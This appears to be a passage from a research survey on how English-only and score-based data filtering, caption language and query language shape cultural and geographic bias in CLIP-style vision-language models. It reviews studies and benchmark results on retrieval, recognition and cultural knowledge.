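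The filter also changed which people appear in the data. Among images with one detected face, face-analysis software labelled 42.1% more as male than as female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. In a rough automatic grouping of faces by race, images grouped as Asian passed the filter least often, followed by those grouped as white, Latino and Black, which does not fit a simple Western preference.

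### Places named in the remaining captions

Basu and colleagues calculated the 48.0% share for the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada from the captions that remain in three finished datasets: Re-LAION (a safer re-release of LAION), DataComp-1B and CC12M. In Re-LAION, 15 countries account for 77.2% of the captions that name a place, and 12 of the top 15 are the same in all three datasets.

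More than half of the captions name no place (55.1% in Re-LAION, 57.6% in DataComp-1B and 58.0% in CC12M). In Re-LAION, the proportion ranges from 19.8% for flags to 83.0% for kitchens, so the profile is least informative about everyday interiors. The profile may also understate the American share, if Americans rarely mention the country when they describe their own kitchens but travellers do.

For eight objects, including hotels, cars and beaches, Basu and colleagues compared each country's share of the Re-LAION pairs with its share of the real objects. On average, 33.8% of countries had less than two-thirds of the share they should have had. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented.

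A country can have more pictures than another but less variety among them. Norway appears more often than Mexico, but its pictures are less diverse and mostly show mountains, views and bridges. Across countries, the rank correlation between the number of pictures and their diversity averaged 0.54 in Re-LAION.

The profile cannot show how much of this imbalance comes from filtering, because at least two of the three datasets had already gone through a CLIP filter. But South America's share is far larger in the Spanish captions than in the English ones, which suggests that an English-only rule reduces it.

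### Training with and without an English filter

The best test of an English filter is to train the same model with and without it. Pouget and colleagues did this with SigLIP, using WebLI, a large collection of pictures and captions from the public web. They prepared three versions of the training data:

- English-only: the pairs whose captions are in English.
- Global: all pairs, with captions in their original languages.
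- Translated global: the same pairs as in the global version, with the other captions machine-translated into English.

For each version, they trained three models from different random starting points. Every model processed 10 billion pairs, counting repeats.

Four tests cover pictures from many parts of the world: the landmarks test, Dollar Street, GeoDE and MaRVL. GeoDE contains pictures of everyday objects that people took in six world regions. For MaRVL, native speakers of Indonesian, Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose the concepts and pictures. ImageNet and MS-COCO, by contrast, contain mostly Western pictures. The table gives average scores in percent.

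| Test | English-only | Global | Translated global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| MaRVL | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| MS-COCO, picture to text, recall at 1 | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| MS-COCO, text to picture, recall at 1 | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 |

All the differences between the first and last columns are statistically significant. Translated global data raised accuracy on landmarks by 5.6 points, but scores on the other three global tests rose by only 1.0 to 1.7. This makes sense because a model can learn what a stove is from English image-text pairs, but it is unlikely to be able to name a particular mosque or tower unless a caption in its training data names it.

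Some groups saw larger changes than the averages show. On Dollar Street, switching from English-only to translated global data lowered accuracy on photographs from North America and Europe and raised it considerably on those from regions such as South America and Africa. The accuracy gap between the richest and poorest households fell from 32.5 to 27.4 points. On MaRVL, scores rose for Indonesian, Turkish and Chinese but hardly changed for Tamil and Swahili, perhaps because the web has fewer captions in those two languages for the filter to remove.

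A developer who chose a filter by its ImageNet and MS-COCO scores would keep the English-only rule. Part of the drop in scores without the rule may come from the fixed length of training, because each non-English pair takes the place of an English one.

Crossmodal-3600 did not reveal the difference either. With English text, retrieval scores did not differ significantly among the three kinds of model. Pouget and colleagues suspect that tourists took most of the photographs from non-Western countries. Twelve of the 100 photographs from the Arab world, for example, show cars.

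### What each comparison holds fixed

All three kinds of model have the same design and amount of training, but which other factors stay the same depends on which kinds are compared.

| Comparison | Stays the same | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| English-only and global | Only the design and amount of training | Pictures, what captions mention, caption language |
| English-only and translated global | Caption language | Pictures, what captions mention, translation errors |
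| Global and translated global | Pictures | Caption language, translation errors |

Only the last comparison isolates the effect of the text's origin. Translating the captions raised landmark accuracy by 3.3 points, from 46.2% to 49.5%. However, the test uses English landmark names, so the global model may have recognised some landmarks without connecting them to those names.

To find out what the vision encoder had learned by itself, Pouget and colleagues set the text encoder aside. They fitted a simple linear classifier to the vision encoder's vectors and had it predict the country where each photograph was taken. These are the percentages of correct answers with up to 25 example photographs per country:

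| Photographs | English-only | Global | Translated global |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDE | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
| Crossmodal-3600 | 26.0 | 34.8 | 33.9 |
| Dollar Street | 24.4 | 30.1 | 29.2 |

The English filter had a large effect here but translation made little difference, so the language of the captions seems to matter little for what the vision encoder learns about places. The 3.3-point gain on landmarks probably comes from a better match with English names.

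The classifier cannot show whether the encoder learned more from the additional pictures or from what their captions mention. A dual encoder learns little from pictures with uninformative captions, so it may need both. One test would be to keep the global pictures but replace their captions with ones written by English speakers who don't know the places. If the encoder still learned to tell countries apart, the pictures would be the main cause.

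Recognising a country also differs from understanding its culture. The classifier could succeed by using road markings or vegetation.

### Combining global and English data

Pouget and colleagues also tried to keep the benefits of both kinds of data by switching from one to the other during training or mixing them throughout.

| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English-only throughout | 43.8% | 70.4% |
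| Translated global, then English for the last sixth | 45.9% | 70.3% |
| Equal mix throughout | 48.3% | 69.7% |
| English, then translated global for the last sixth | 46.2% | 68.5% |
| English, then translated global for the last third | 49.2% | 68.4% |
| Translated global throughout | 49.5% | 68.2% |

The model trained first on global data and then on English data matched the English-only model on ImageNet and scored about two points higher on landmarks, but it lost most of the 5.6-point gain from global data. The model trained on the equal mix kept much more of that gain and lost less than a point on ImageNet.

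Pouget and colleagues conclude that later training on global data cannot make up for starting with English only. Their landmark scores support this when the model gets global data for the last sixth of training, but not when it gets global data for the last third. With global data for the last third, the model scored 49.2%, almost the same as one trained on global data from the start. The scores for the combined approaches have no error margins, and the main models' landmark scores have margins of 0.5 to 1.3 points, so small differences in this table may be due to chance.

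Global data also kept its advantage after score filtering, at least when the filter was trained on global pairs. Pouget and colleagues used such a filter to remove about 60% of the data, then trained two models on a billion pairs each. The model trained on translated global data scored 30.7% on landmarks, compared with 28.2% for the English-only model.

### Translating captions before scoring them

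Most score filters rely on models trained on English. In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) tested whether translation could stop such a filter from discarding good pairs in other languages. They translated the captions of 128 million pairs from DataComp's pool into English, scored the pairs with a dual encoder built for filtering, and trained a new CLIP model on the top 20%.

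With the original captions, 14.9 million of the 25.6 million selected pairs were in English. With translated captions, 11.0 million of the selected pairs were originally in English. The two selections had 17.1 million pairs in common, so translating the captions replaced about a third of the pictures.

The last column of this table gives accuracy on GeoDE for the region where the model does worst. The retrieval score averages three tests.

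| Pictures selected by | Captions used in training | ImageNet | Retrieval | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original captions | Original | 31.6% | 28.2% | 68.8% |
| Original captions | Translated | 30.4% | 26.8% | 66.8% |
| Translated captions | Translated | 32.9% | 29.6% | 70.9% |
| Translated captions | Machine-written | 28.3% | 35.0% | 69.6% |
| Both selections combined | Original and translated | 33.6% | 30.1% | 72.5% |

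The first two rows use the same pictures, and translating their captions lowered every score. Translation errors are a likely reason. Web captions are often fragments, and the translation model turned a Romanian advertisement for a double bed into "Bedroom floor", "married". When the translated captions were also used to choose which pairs to keep, scores rose above those of the original selection. This gain did not come from having all the text in one language, since translation alone lowered the scores.

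The remaining explanations are the new pictures and what their captions mention. Nguyen and colleagues tried to separate the two by keeping the new pictures and replacing their captions with descriptions from BLIP-2, a captioning model. ImageNet accuracy fell from 32.9% to 28.3%, and they conclude that more diverse pictures may not be enough without the diverse captions.

The GeoDE results suggest a larger role for the pictures. When machine-written captions replaced the translated ones, accuracy in the worst region fell only from 70.9% to 69.6%, still above the 68.8% for the original selection. With a looser filter that kept 30% of the pairs, the original selection scored 66.3%, the translated one 71.8% and the one with machine-written captions 70.3%. About four of the 5.5 points gained therefore remained without the translated captions.

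Neither interpretation is certain, because machine-written captions affect scores regardless of what the pictures show. They raised the retrieval score by more than five points. A fair comparison would also need BLIP-2 captions for the original selection. Nguyen and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and note that BLIP-2 was trained on relatively few multilingual examples, so it may describe unfamiliar pictures poorly.

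A classifier could tell pictures with English captions from pictures with non-English captions 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The captions differed too, even after the translation model had processed both sets. On a scale where 1 means the same distribution of text, English and non-English captions scored 0.62, while two random samples of captions of the same kind scored about 0.96.

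The looser filter also helped in places whose languages gained less. GeoDE accuracy rose in all six regions, by 4.2 points on average and by 5.5 in Africa, although African languages made up only a small part of the data. Pictures from many other places may have helped the model recognize objects that vary in appearance.

A model trained on an English-only selection from the same pool scored just 28.3% on ImageNet, although English-only data gave Pouget and colleagues their best result on that test. The size of the pool probably matters, since this selection contained only 16 million pairs. With so few English pairs, adding good pairs from other languages can help even on a Western test.

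### What speakers of many languages leave unsaid

Captions in different languages mention different things, but some information may be rare in all of them. People seldom write down what is obvious or irrelevant to their readers, a tendency called reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) estimated that in the English part of LAION, 0.1% of captions describe where one object is relative to another, 0.1% state that something is absent, 0.2% place an event before or after another, and about 1.7% give a count.

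To see whether other languages supply this information, they tested the CLIP model that Nguyen and colleagues had trained with translated captions. They compared it with a model of the same size trained on LAION's English captions:

| Task | English captions | With translated captions | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of objects | 30.6% | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Absence | 11.5% | 15.5% | 25.0% |
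| Before or after | 58.5% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Counting | 43.4% | 23.3% | 11.1% |

Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages leave these things out. The comparison doesn't fully support this, because Nguyen and colleagues' model processed at most 1.28 billion pairs in training, while the LAION models processed at least 3 billion. The counting pictures also come from LAION, which favours the English model. Still, even with translated captions, the model did not score far above chance on position or on before and after, and it remained below chance on absence.

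People can supply the information when asked. The share of new captions that mentioned something absent rose from 2% with the instructions used for MS-COCO to 52% with instructions that explicitly requested it.

None of these tasks concerns culture, but reporting bias could also lead captions to omit cultural information. A family sharing a photograph of its own dinner has little reason to name the country or explain the dish. Including the family's language in the training data would add the photograph, but the caption might still lack those facts.

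### Filtered datasets and social associations

Filtering may also affect the traits and feelings that models associate with groups of people. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, tested 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They measured whether words and pictures for one group lie closer to pleasant material than those for another group do. For a word or picture w, the association is

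s(w) = average similarity to pleasant items − average similarity to unpleasant items

The size of the bias is the difference between the two groups' average associations, divided by the standard deviation across all their items. The groups differed in race, gender or age, and two baseline tests compared flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons.

Ghate and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a model contributed to its bias. The training dataset was the strongest predictor. The model's design, its size and the amount of training data had no significant effect. Compared with models trained on CC12M, effects were 0.33 larger in models trained on LAION and 0.61 larger in models trained on data selected by a neural network trained for filtering. Many of the datasets with high bias had gone through filters designed to improve test scores.

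However, the regression pools the social comparisons with the two baselines. A model that links flowers more strongly with pleasantness therefore counts as more biased, even though that association is harmless and tends to accompany better scores on classification and retrieval tasks. Some of the apparent effect of filtering could arise because models trained on cleaner data learn all associations more strongly.

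The datasets differ in both captions and pictures, so the result also cannot show the effect of either alone. CC12M's builders replaced people's names in captions with a general word for a person, which Ghate and colleagues think may have reduced bias. Training on the same pictures with and without the names in the captions would test this. All of Ghate and colleagues' tests were in English and measured associations, so they provide little evidence of how well a model recognises things from different cultures.

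### Heavily represented countries outside the West

*Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models* (Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests models for cultural bias by asking them to name the country for photographs from Country211, a geographically diverse collection. This test offers a way to check whether models perform well on Western pictures and badly on all others, as the evidence on filters might suggest.

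*World in a Frame* (2025) used a similar task, and its results did not split between Western and non-Western countries. On pictures that did not mix elements from different cultures, models were particularly accurate for India, South Korea, Japan and China, as well as Italy, Poland and the United States. Models often labelled pictures from other Asian countries and from Africa as Indian or Chinese, and pictures from Europe and North America as American.

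A tendency to favour countries that are common in the training data would explain these errors. Suppose a dish looks twice as typical of Nepal as of India, but the data contains 20 times as many pictures of Indian food as of Nepali food. India is then the better guess by ten to one. The same tendency raises accuracy on Indian pictures, because a model that often answers "India" will get more of them right. High accuracy for a country should therefore be read together with how often the model wrongly names that country.

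English filters may affect India less than many other non-Western countries because so much English text is about India. In the English web documents that Sahu and colleagues tagged for culture, India appeared more often than the United Kingdom. This explanation cannot account for the high scores for China, Japan and South Korea, which may reflect training on captions in their languages or the large number of pictures from those countries.

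Models can also favour one country over a less represented neighbour in the same region. *When East Asia Loses Its Names* reports that models captioning cultural objects from China, Japan and Korea assigned those from less represented countries to a more dominant neighbour or just called them "Asian". A test divided only into Western and East Asian halves would miss these errors.

Even for India, identifying the country is easier than naming what the picture shows. *IndiaCultureVL-Bench* tested four small open models on 100 synthetic pictures of Indian food, festivals, crafts and other subjects. The models attributed 84% to 99.9% of the pictures to India on average, but often failed to name instruments such as the veena and tabla, the dance kathak, or well-known dishes such as butter chicken. An image generator may add stock Indian features that make the country easy to guess, so the gap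 could be smaller for real photographs.

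## Retrieval: how caption and query text shape which images and texts are returned

Filtered training data makes a dual encoder handle some places and customs better than others. This can affect which pictures come first in a search engine built on the model. The effect depends on both the training captions and the words the user types.

### From a query to a ranking

Suppose someone searches a photo collection for "wedding". The text encoder turns the query into a vector q, and the system ranks the pictures by their similarity to it. Because all the vectors have length one, the similarity of a picture a is simply the product q · a. Picture a ranks above picture b when

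q · a > q · b, which is the same as q · (a − b) > 0.

The ranking of pictures for a query depends only on the differences between their similarity scores. If the Basque word for "wedding" had a similarity 0.05 lower than the English word with every picture, the ranking would stay the same. But if "wedding" has a similarity of 0.31 with a photograph of a white dress and 0.29 with one of a red sari, a relative shift of just over 0.02 in favor of the sari reverses their order.

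Text can cause such a shift in several ways. If most training captions with the word "wedding" accompanied pictures of white dresses, training will have moved the word's vector towards the vectors of those pictures. If the model learned from few Basque captions, it may place the Basque word for "wedding" badly. A short query also gives little context for ambiguous words, such as the dish name makloube. The picture vectors also depend on the training captions.

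The mix of images in the collection also affects the results. If it contains 900 photographs of weddings with white dresses and 100 of other weddings, the white dresses will probably fill most of the first page even if the query vector is equally close to both kinds. A one-sided page of results is therefore not enough to show that the text caused the imbalance.

### From associations to search results

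Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the associations in a model's vectors also appear in its search results. They studied race and gender groups rather than national cultures, so their results concern unequal associations and not unequal accuracy. For a picture or text with vector w, they measured its association with two sets of items, A and B:

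es(w, A, B) = (mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)) / standard deviation of cos(w, x)

Here a is an item in A, b is an item in B, and x is an item in either set. Suppose a portrait has an average similarity of 0.21 with pleasant words and 0.22 with unpleasant ones, and the standard deviation is 0.02. The result is −0.5, so the portrait is more similar on average to the unpleasant words.

Ghate and colleagues ran one test on 1,000 portraits of Black women. They took about 20,000 English words that people had rated from negative to positive and placed each in a neutral sentence, such as "This is the word happy". For each portrait, they calculated the association with the 25 most positive and 25 most negative words. They then retrieved the 500 sentences closest to the portrait and averaged the ratings of their words. They computed the rank correlation between these two measures across the 1,000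 portraits. A high correlation means that the sentences retrieved for portraits closer to negative words also contain more negative words.

They repeated such tests with six groups, three models and both directions of retrieval. The 114 correlations averaged 0.83. Of these, 42 came from baseline tests that did not measure bias, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The four experiments on bias had average correlations of 0.78 to 0.91, so leaving out the baselines would change the overall average little.

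A strong correlation is unsurprising because both measures come from the same vectors. In the portrait test, the 50 sentences used to measure association were also among the retrieval candidates. Ghate and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not fully establish causality. It also cannot show whether captions or photographs produced the associations, because the study changed neither.

A test of the vectors alone predicts search results better for some groups than for others. When BLIP-2 retrieved pictures for phrases naming a group, the correlation between the test results and the search results was 0.86 for White women but 0.51 for Asian men.

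### German captions of the same photographs

To find out how much captions matter, Buettner and Kovashka (2024), in *Quantifying the Gaps Between Translation and Native Perception in Training*, changed the training captions and kept the photographs the same. They used 31,014 photographs from Flickr, each with five English and five German captions. The German captions came from 185 native speakers who looked at the photographs. Professional translators also translated one English caption per photograph into German, working only from the text.

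Buettner and Kovashka started with mCLIP, a version of CLIP with a multilingual text encoder. They fine-tuned separate copies on the same 9,666 photographs, with one caption per photograph, and tested them on 10,668 others with native German captions. They scored each copy by mean recall, the average of recall at 1, 5 and 10 across image-to-text and text-to-image retrieval.

| Training captions | Mean recall | Gain over the row above |
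|---|---|---|
| None (mCLIP without fine-tuning) | 24.5 | |
| English | 26.9 | 2.4 |
| English, machine-translated into German | 33.4 | 6.5 |
| English, human-translated into German | 36.8 | 3.4 |
| Native German | 38.4 | 1.6 |

Training on native German captions gave a score 11.5 points higher than training on English ones. The photographs were the same, so the difference must come from the text. Training in German, even with machine translations, accounted for 6.5 of those points.

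Retrieval scored 5.0 points higher with captions written by native German speakers than with English captions machine-translated into German. Using human translators closed 3.4 points of that gap. Buettner and Kovashka attribute those 3.4 points to translation quality and the remaining 1.6 to differences in how English and German speakers perceive pictures. Rewriting the English captions before machine translation closed up to 1.3 points of the gap.

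### Perception or writing style

The last 1.6 points could also come from writing style. The native German captions used for training and testing come from the same collection, with the same group of writers and the same instructions. A model trained on them can learn their usual length and sentence structure. The human translations instead follow English sentences, and the translators could not check ambiguous words against the picture.

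Some evidence suggests that the writers also chose different things to mention. Buettner and Kovashka translated the German captions into English and counted the objects mentioned in both sets. The English captions mentioned objects about 50% more often, including shirts (112% more) and hats (60% more), but the German captions mentioned tables 37% more often and beds 20% more. If the German captions were simply shorter, they should have mentioned furniture less often too. They also used more specific words for people, such as "workers" or "athletes".

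These choices seem to affect what a model learns, at least for furniture. The native German training captions mentioned furniture 1,488 times, compared with 1,191 times in the human translations. The model trained on native captions detected 20% of the furniture mentioned in the test captions, compared with 16% for the model trained on translations.

The results for animals don't fit this explanation. The native captions mentioned animals slightly less often than the translations, yet the model trained on native captions detected 55% of the animals mentioned in the test captions, compared with 44% for the model trained on translations. It also detected more animals that the test captions did not mention. Buettner and Kovashka set a similarity threshold for counting an object as detected, and that threshold may just have been more lenient for this model.

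Clumsy German is a less likely explanation. Two German speakers rated 97% of a sample of the human translations as good or great, compared with 77% of the machine translations. However, they did not rate any captions written directly in German, so these scores have no native baseline.

A better test would use German captions from a different collection, such as Crossmodal-3600. If the model trained on native captions kept its lead there, shared style would be a less convincing explanation. For now, the 1.6-point difference is best treated as the combined effect of perception and style. The difference is also small, and the published averages have no error margins.

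The gap might be larger for languages whose speakers have less in common with English speakers. In Crossmodal-3600, Buettner and Kovashka counted 502 mentions of buildings in the Swahili captions, compared with an average of 245 in European languages. Hindi and Bengali captions mentioned trees more than twice as often as captions in European languages did. The habits of a few annotators could explain part of these differences.

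### Changing only the language of the query

A trained model can also respond differently to the same query in different languages. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (de Curtò, Liz and de Zarzà, 2026) tested this using the same vision encoder and pictures for every language. The test used 210 driving scenes and 11 everyday nouns, such as "car", "road" and "traffic light", in English and 12 other languages (counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately).

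They computed the similarity between the word and each part of a picture, rather than ranking pictures. This gives a heat map of where the model finds the best match. They then compared the region highlighted for each language with the region highlighted for the English word. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 means the regions are identical.

| Model | Nine better-resourced languages | Arabic, Basque and Luxembourgish |
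|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Larger | 0.61 | 0.46 |

The image vectors were the same for every language, so the differences must come from the text encoder. They reflect a language penalty rather than a cultural one, because the words name ordinary things that people in all these places know.

With the larger model, agreement with English was 0.03 higher for Arabic but 0.06 lower for Basque and 0.08 lower for Luxembourgish. De Curtò and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too little Basque and Luxembourgish for a larger model to make use of. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much text in each language the models were trained on.

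A low score means only that the region differs from the English one. De Curtò and colleagues did not check the regions against the objects' actual positions, so the English region may sometimes have been the wrong one. The effect on search results is unclear, because a picture could still rank first even if the Basque word for "car" highlights the wrong part of a street scene. In the larger model, the highest similarity in each picture averaged about 94% of the English value, so looking for low similarity scores would not reliably catch the problem.

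### Multilingual retrieval in 2026

The strongest recent models retrieve about as well in other languages as in English. *Clipstral* (Tomasini, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) introduced a dual encoder from the French company Mistral and compared it with other open models on Crossmodal-3600. The table gives recall at 1 in percent, averaged over both retrieval directions.

| Model | English | Average of 35 other languages |
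|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding (8 billion parameters) | 61.7 | 66.3 |
| Clipstral | 57.8 | 59.7 |
| MetaCLIP 2 (largest version) | 51.1 | 56.7 |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | 58.5 | 53.6 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version tested) | 53.4 | 49.7 |
| PE-Core-G | 56.3 | 13.7 |
| TIPSv2-L | 60.1 | 3.7 |

The last two models work well in English but fail in most other languages. A developer who tested only in English would rank TIPSv2-L above Clipstral.

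The scores for the top three models do not show that they handle other languages better than English, because Crossmodal-3600 has different captions in each language and the English ones contain unusually little detail. Pouget and colleagues' English-only model scored about 12 percentage points higher on English translations of the other captions than on the original English ones. Clipstral scores only two points higher in other languages than in English, so it may still do worse in those languages when the captions are equally detailed.

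Tests that use the same content in every language avoid this problem but still show gaps. On one image retrieval measure in *PaMuk-Bench* (2026), an English-only CLIP model's score fell from 0.177 in English to 0.063 in French and 0.001 in Arabic. The score of a CLIP model with a multilingual text encoder fell less, from 0.206 in English to 0.171 in French and 0.130 in Arabic.

*MultiInpaintCOCO*, which has pairs of nearly identical pictures, also uses translated captions. An example counts as correct only if the model picks the right caption for each picture and the right picture for each caption. Across 12 models, accuracy averaged 61.7% in English, 50.0% in Japanese and 36.4% in Azerbaijani. Languages with more text on the web generally had higher scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.56.

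Much of this gap seems to depend on the text encoder. The four SigLIP 2 models scored 34–43% in Azerbaijani and 68–72% in English. MEXMA-SigLIP 2, which combines a SigLIP vision encoder with a different multilingual text encoder, scored 65.7% in Azerbaijani and 67.8% in English. The models may differ in other ways, but a SigLIP vision encoder can evidently support almost equal accuracy in the two languages.

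The preference for English captions in this benchmark varies with the competing language. When a correct caption in one language competed with a wrong one in the other, the models made on average 24 more errors in favour of English than in favour of Azerbaijani per 100 two-picture examples. The difference was 15 for Slovak and 9 for German. The picture stayed the same when the languages were swapped, so this preference comes from the text.

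The preference had little effect when the wrong caption described an unrelated picture, because the models rarely made mistakes in those cases. It matters most when the candidates are almost alike, as in a multilingual archive with many similar texts. The preference also varies by model. The smaller NLLB-SigLIP model was biased against European languages.

### Why equal recall can hide a cultural gap

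Recall by language says little about culture if every language is tested on the same photographs. A model that handles photographs from one region badly will lose accuracy in all languages, and the loss cancels out when they are compared. This hypothetical example shows recall in percent for a collection with equal numbers of photographs from two regions:

| Query language | Photographs from region A | Photographs from region B | All photographs |
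|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Language B | 70 | 50 | 60 |

Overall recall is the same in both languages, but in each it is 20 points lower for photographs from region B. The gap appears only when recall is broken down by the photographs' origin.

Even that breakdown may not reveal a lack of cultural knowledge. A model may be able to find a photograph of a ceremony among 3,600 varied pictures just by matching "women in yellow dresses sitting around a table", without connecting the picture to the ceremony's name or distinguishing it from similar ceremonies elsewhere.

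Some methods also add languages without changing how the model represents images. *uCLIP* (2025) connects CLIP's vision encoder to an existing multilingual text encoder and keeps both frozen during training. In five less-resourced European languages, including Czech and Finnish, the correct caption ranked in the top ten for an average of 71.8% of the Crossmodal-3600 photographs. Such methods let more people search in their own language, but they don't improve the vision encoder's representation of those people's food or clothing.

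### Searching for weddings, funerals and breakfasts

Testing cultural knowledge requires pictures chosen for their cultural content. *From Local Concepts to Universals* (Bhatia, Ravi and colleagues, 2024) introduces GlobalRG, a benchmark built for this purpose. The queries in its retrieval test are the English names of 20 concepts found in every culture, such as "breakfast", "funeral" and "wedding". The test has 3,000 pictures, three for each concept in each of 50 countries.

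The test measures precision, the share of the top results that show the right concept, and diversity, which depends on where those results come from. Diversity is based on the entropy

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the results from country i. The score is scaled so that 1 means an even spread across countries. A second version uses ten world regions instead.

Across seven models, precision in the top ten results ranged from 62% to 79.5%. Diversity in the top five ranged from 92% to 98% by country and from 66% to 74% by region.

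The high scores by country are less impressive than they look because random selection would also score high. The collection has 150 pictures of each concept and only three from any one country, so five pictures drawn at random would come from five different countries about 87% of the time. The lower scores by region are also hard to interpret, since Europe supplies about a quarter of the countries and random results would often include more than one European picture.

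Bhatia and colleagues looked at the top five pictures that three models returned for four of the concepts. The breakfast pictures came from various countries but mostly showed eggs, sausages and toast. Most funeral pictures showed black dresses and came from Europe. For "wedding", BLIP-2 favoured pictures from the Middle East, but these still showed white dresses. A model can therefore return pictures from many countries that all resemble one culture's version of the concept.

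The preferred region varied by model. For the query "farming", CLIP and BLIP-2 mostly returned images of large green fields and modern machinery from Western countries, while another model, CoCa, returned images of people working in fields in Africa and the Middle East.

Brides in many countries wear white dresses, so a white dress is not in itself an error. Showing that a model favours them would require knowing how many of the 150 wedding pictures contain them. Bhatia and colleagues also didn't vary the text. Searching the same pictures with the Hindi or Turkish word for "wedding" would show whether the preference depends on the English word.

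*CultureCLIP* (2025) uses the same pictures but turns the retrieval test into a choice between sentences that name different countries, such as "The picture depicts a kind of breakfast in Japan". This tests whether a model can identify the country, but not which breakfasts it would return for a query that names no country.

### Unfamiliar words or unfamiliar pictures

In GlobalRG's second test, models had to draw a box around a named item specific to one culture. People from 15 countries chose the 591 pictures, each of which shows the item among other things. Average accuracy was 64.6% for North America, 47.0% for Latin America and 44.5% for Europe. Four general-purpose models scored 19% to 28% on pictures from Southeast Asia.

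All the North American pictures came from Canada, which had just 26 items. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gap may be different for current models.

When asked to find a bayong, a type of bag from the Philippines, in one picture, the models often drew the box around a person instead. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the models were unfamiliar with both the word and the bag's appearance. But a model might recognise the bag and not know its name. Canadian items may have an advantage, since many of their names are probably ordinary English words.

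One way to separate the two explanations is to translate the text and keep the pictures. Gomes, Zerva and Martins (2025), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning*, did this with MaRVL's pictures and native captions. They tested whether a model gave higher similarity scores to pictures that fit a caption than to pictures that did not. A multilingual CLIP model used the original captions, and an English-only model with a vision encoder of the same design used machine translations into English. These are the percentages of correct answers on the harder version of the test:

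| Language | Original caption, multilingual model | English translation, English-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 87.0 | 79.1 |
| Indonesian | 82.3 | 81.2 |
| Chinese | 80.1 | 79.9 |
| Tamil | 74.7 | 85.3 |
| Swahili | 65.3 | 70.1 |

With the translations, the English-only model scored 10.6 points higher than the multilingual model on the same Tamil pictures, so much of the multilingual model's low score probably came from how it handled Tamil text rather than from poor knowledge of the pictures. Translation helped less for Swahili, and accuracy remained well below that for the other languages. The rest of the gap could come from the pictures, translation errors or harder captions.

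For Turkish, however, translation lowered accuracy by 7.9 points. Gomes and colleagues conclude that translating captions for an English-only model works worse than using a multilingual model directly, but on this version of the test, average accuracy over the five languages was 79.1% with translation and 77.9% without.

English has no common word for "bayong", so translating it would not show why the models missed the bag, but replacing the name with a description such as "woven bag" could. If the models then found the bag, the problem was that they didn't know the word. If they still drew a box around a person, the problem would more likely be in how they process the picture.

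## Asking the same cultural question with and without the picture

A model that cannot find a bayong, a type of bag, in a photograph may lack information about such bags, or it may have that information and fail to recognise one. Paired tests are designed to separate these possibilities by using two versions of the same factual question. The text version names the object, while the picture version shows it and replaces the name with a general phrase such as "this bag".

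| | Right with the picture | Wrong with the picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the name** | The model has the fact and can reach it from the picture | The model has the fact, but recognition probably failed |
| **Wrong with the name** | The picture gave extra clues, the model guessed, or it did not know the name | The model probably lacks the fact, and may or may not recognise the thing |

A drop in accuracy between the two versions indicates cultural bias only if its size differs across cultures. A model that lost ten points on every culture's pictures would have a general weakness in connecting pictures with facts.

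### When the picture replaces the name

*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents CulturalBind, which contains 3,216 photographs of 1,090 cultural concepts from 14 regions, including dishes, instruments and festivals. It also has 5,298 questions, based on Wikipedia, about facts that a photograph cannot show. One question is where people commonly play the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, at weddings. The version with a picture replaces the name with "this wind instrument".

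They also asked models to describe each concept from its name alone and to name it from a photograph. The table gives scores out of 100 for the smallest and largest model in each family, plus GPT-5.2.

| Model | Fact, from the name | Fact, from the picture | Drop | Description, from the name | Name, from the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 4B | 24.8 | 15.5 | 9.3 | 35.7 | 18.6 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 38.9 | 20.1 | 18.8 | 60.9 | 25.7 |
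| Qwen3-VL 4B | 32.4 | 23.9 | 8.5 | 56.2 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 47.1 | 28.1 | 19.0 | 77.4 | 36.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.1 | 21.2 | 9.9 | 54.2 | 31.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.2 | 33.7 | 18.5 | 82.8 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.7 | 40.2 | 27.5 | 90.5 | 44.6 |

All 11 models did worse when the picture replaced the name, by 8.5 to 27.5 points. The drop seems to come from losing the name rather than from being distracted by the picture, since showing both together raised scores by 0.4 to 2.1 points in a check on three models.

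Larger models gained much more in text knowledge than in recognition. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3-VL model, the description score rose by 21 points and the naming score by less than 2. This may be because developers often enlarge the language backbone without enlarging the vision encoder to match, though Nikandrou and colleagues did not test this.

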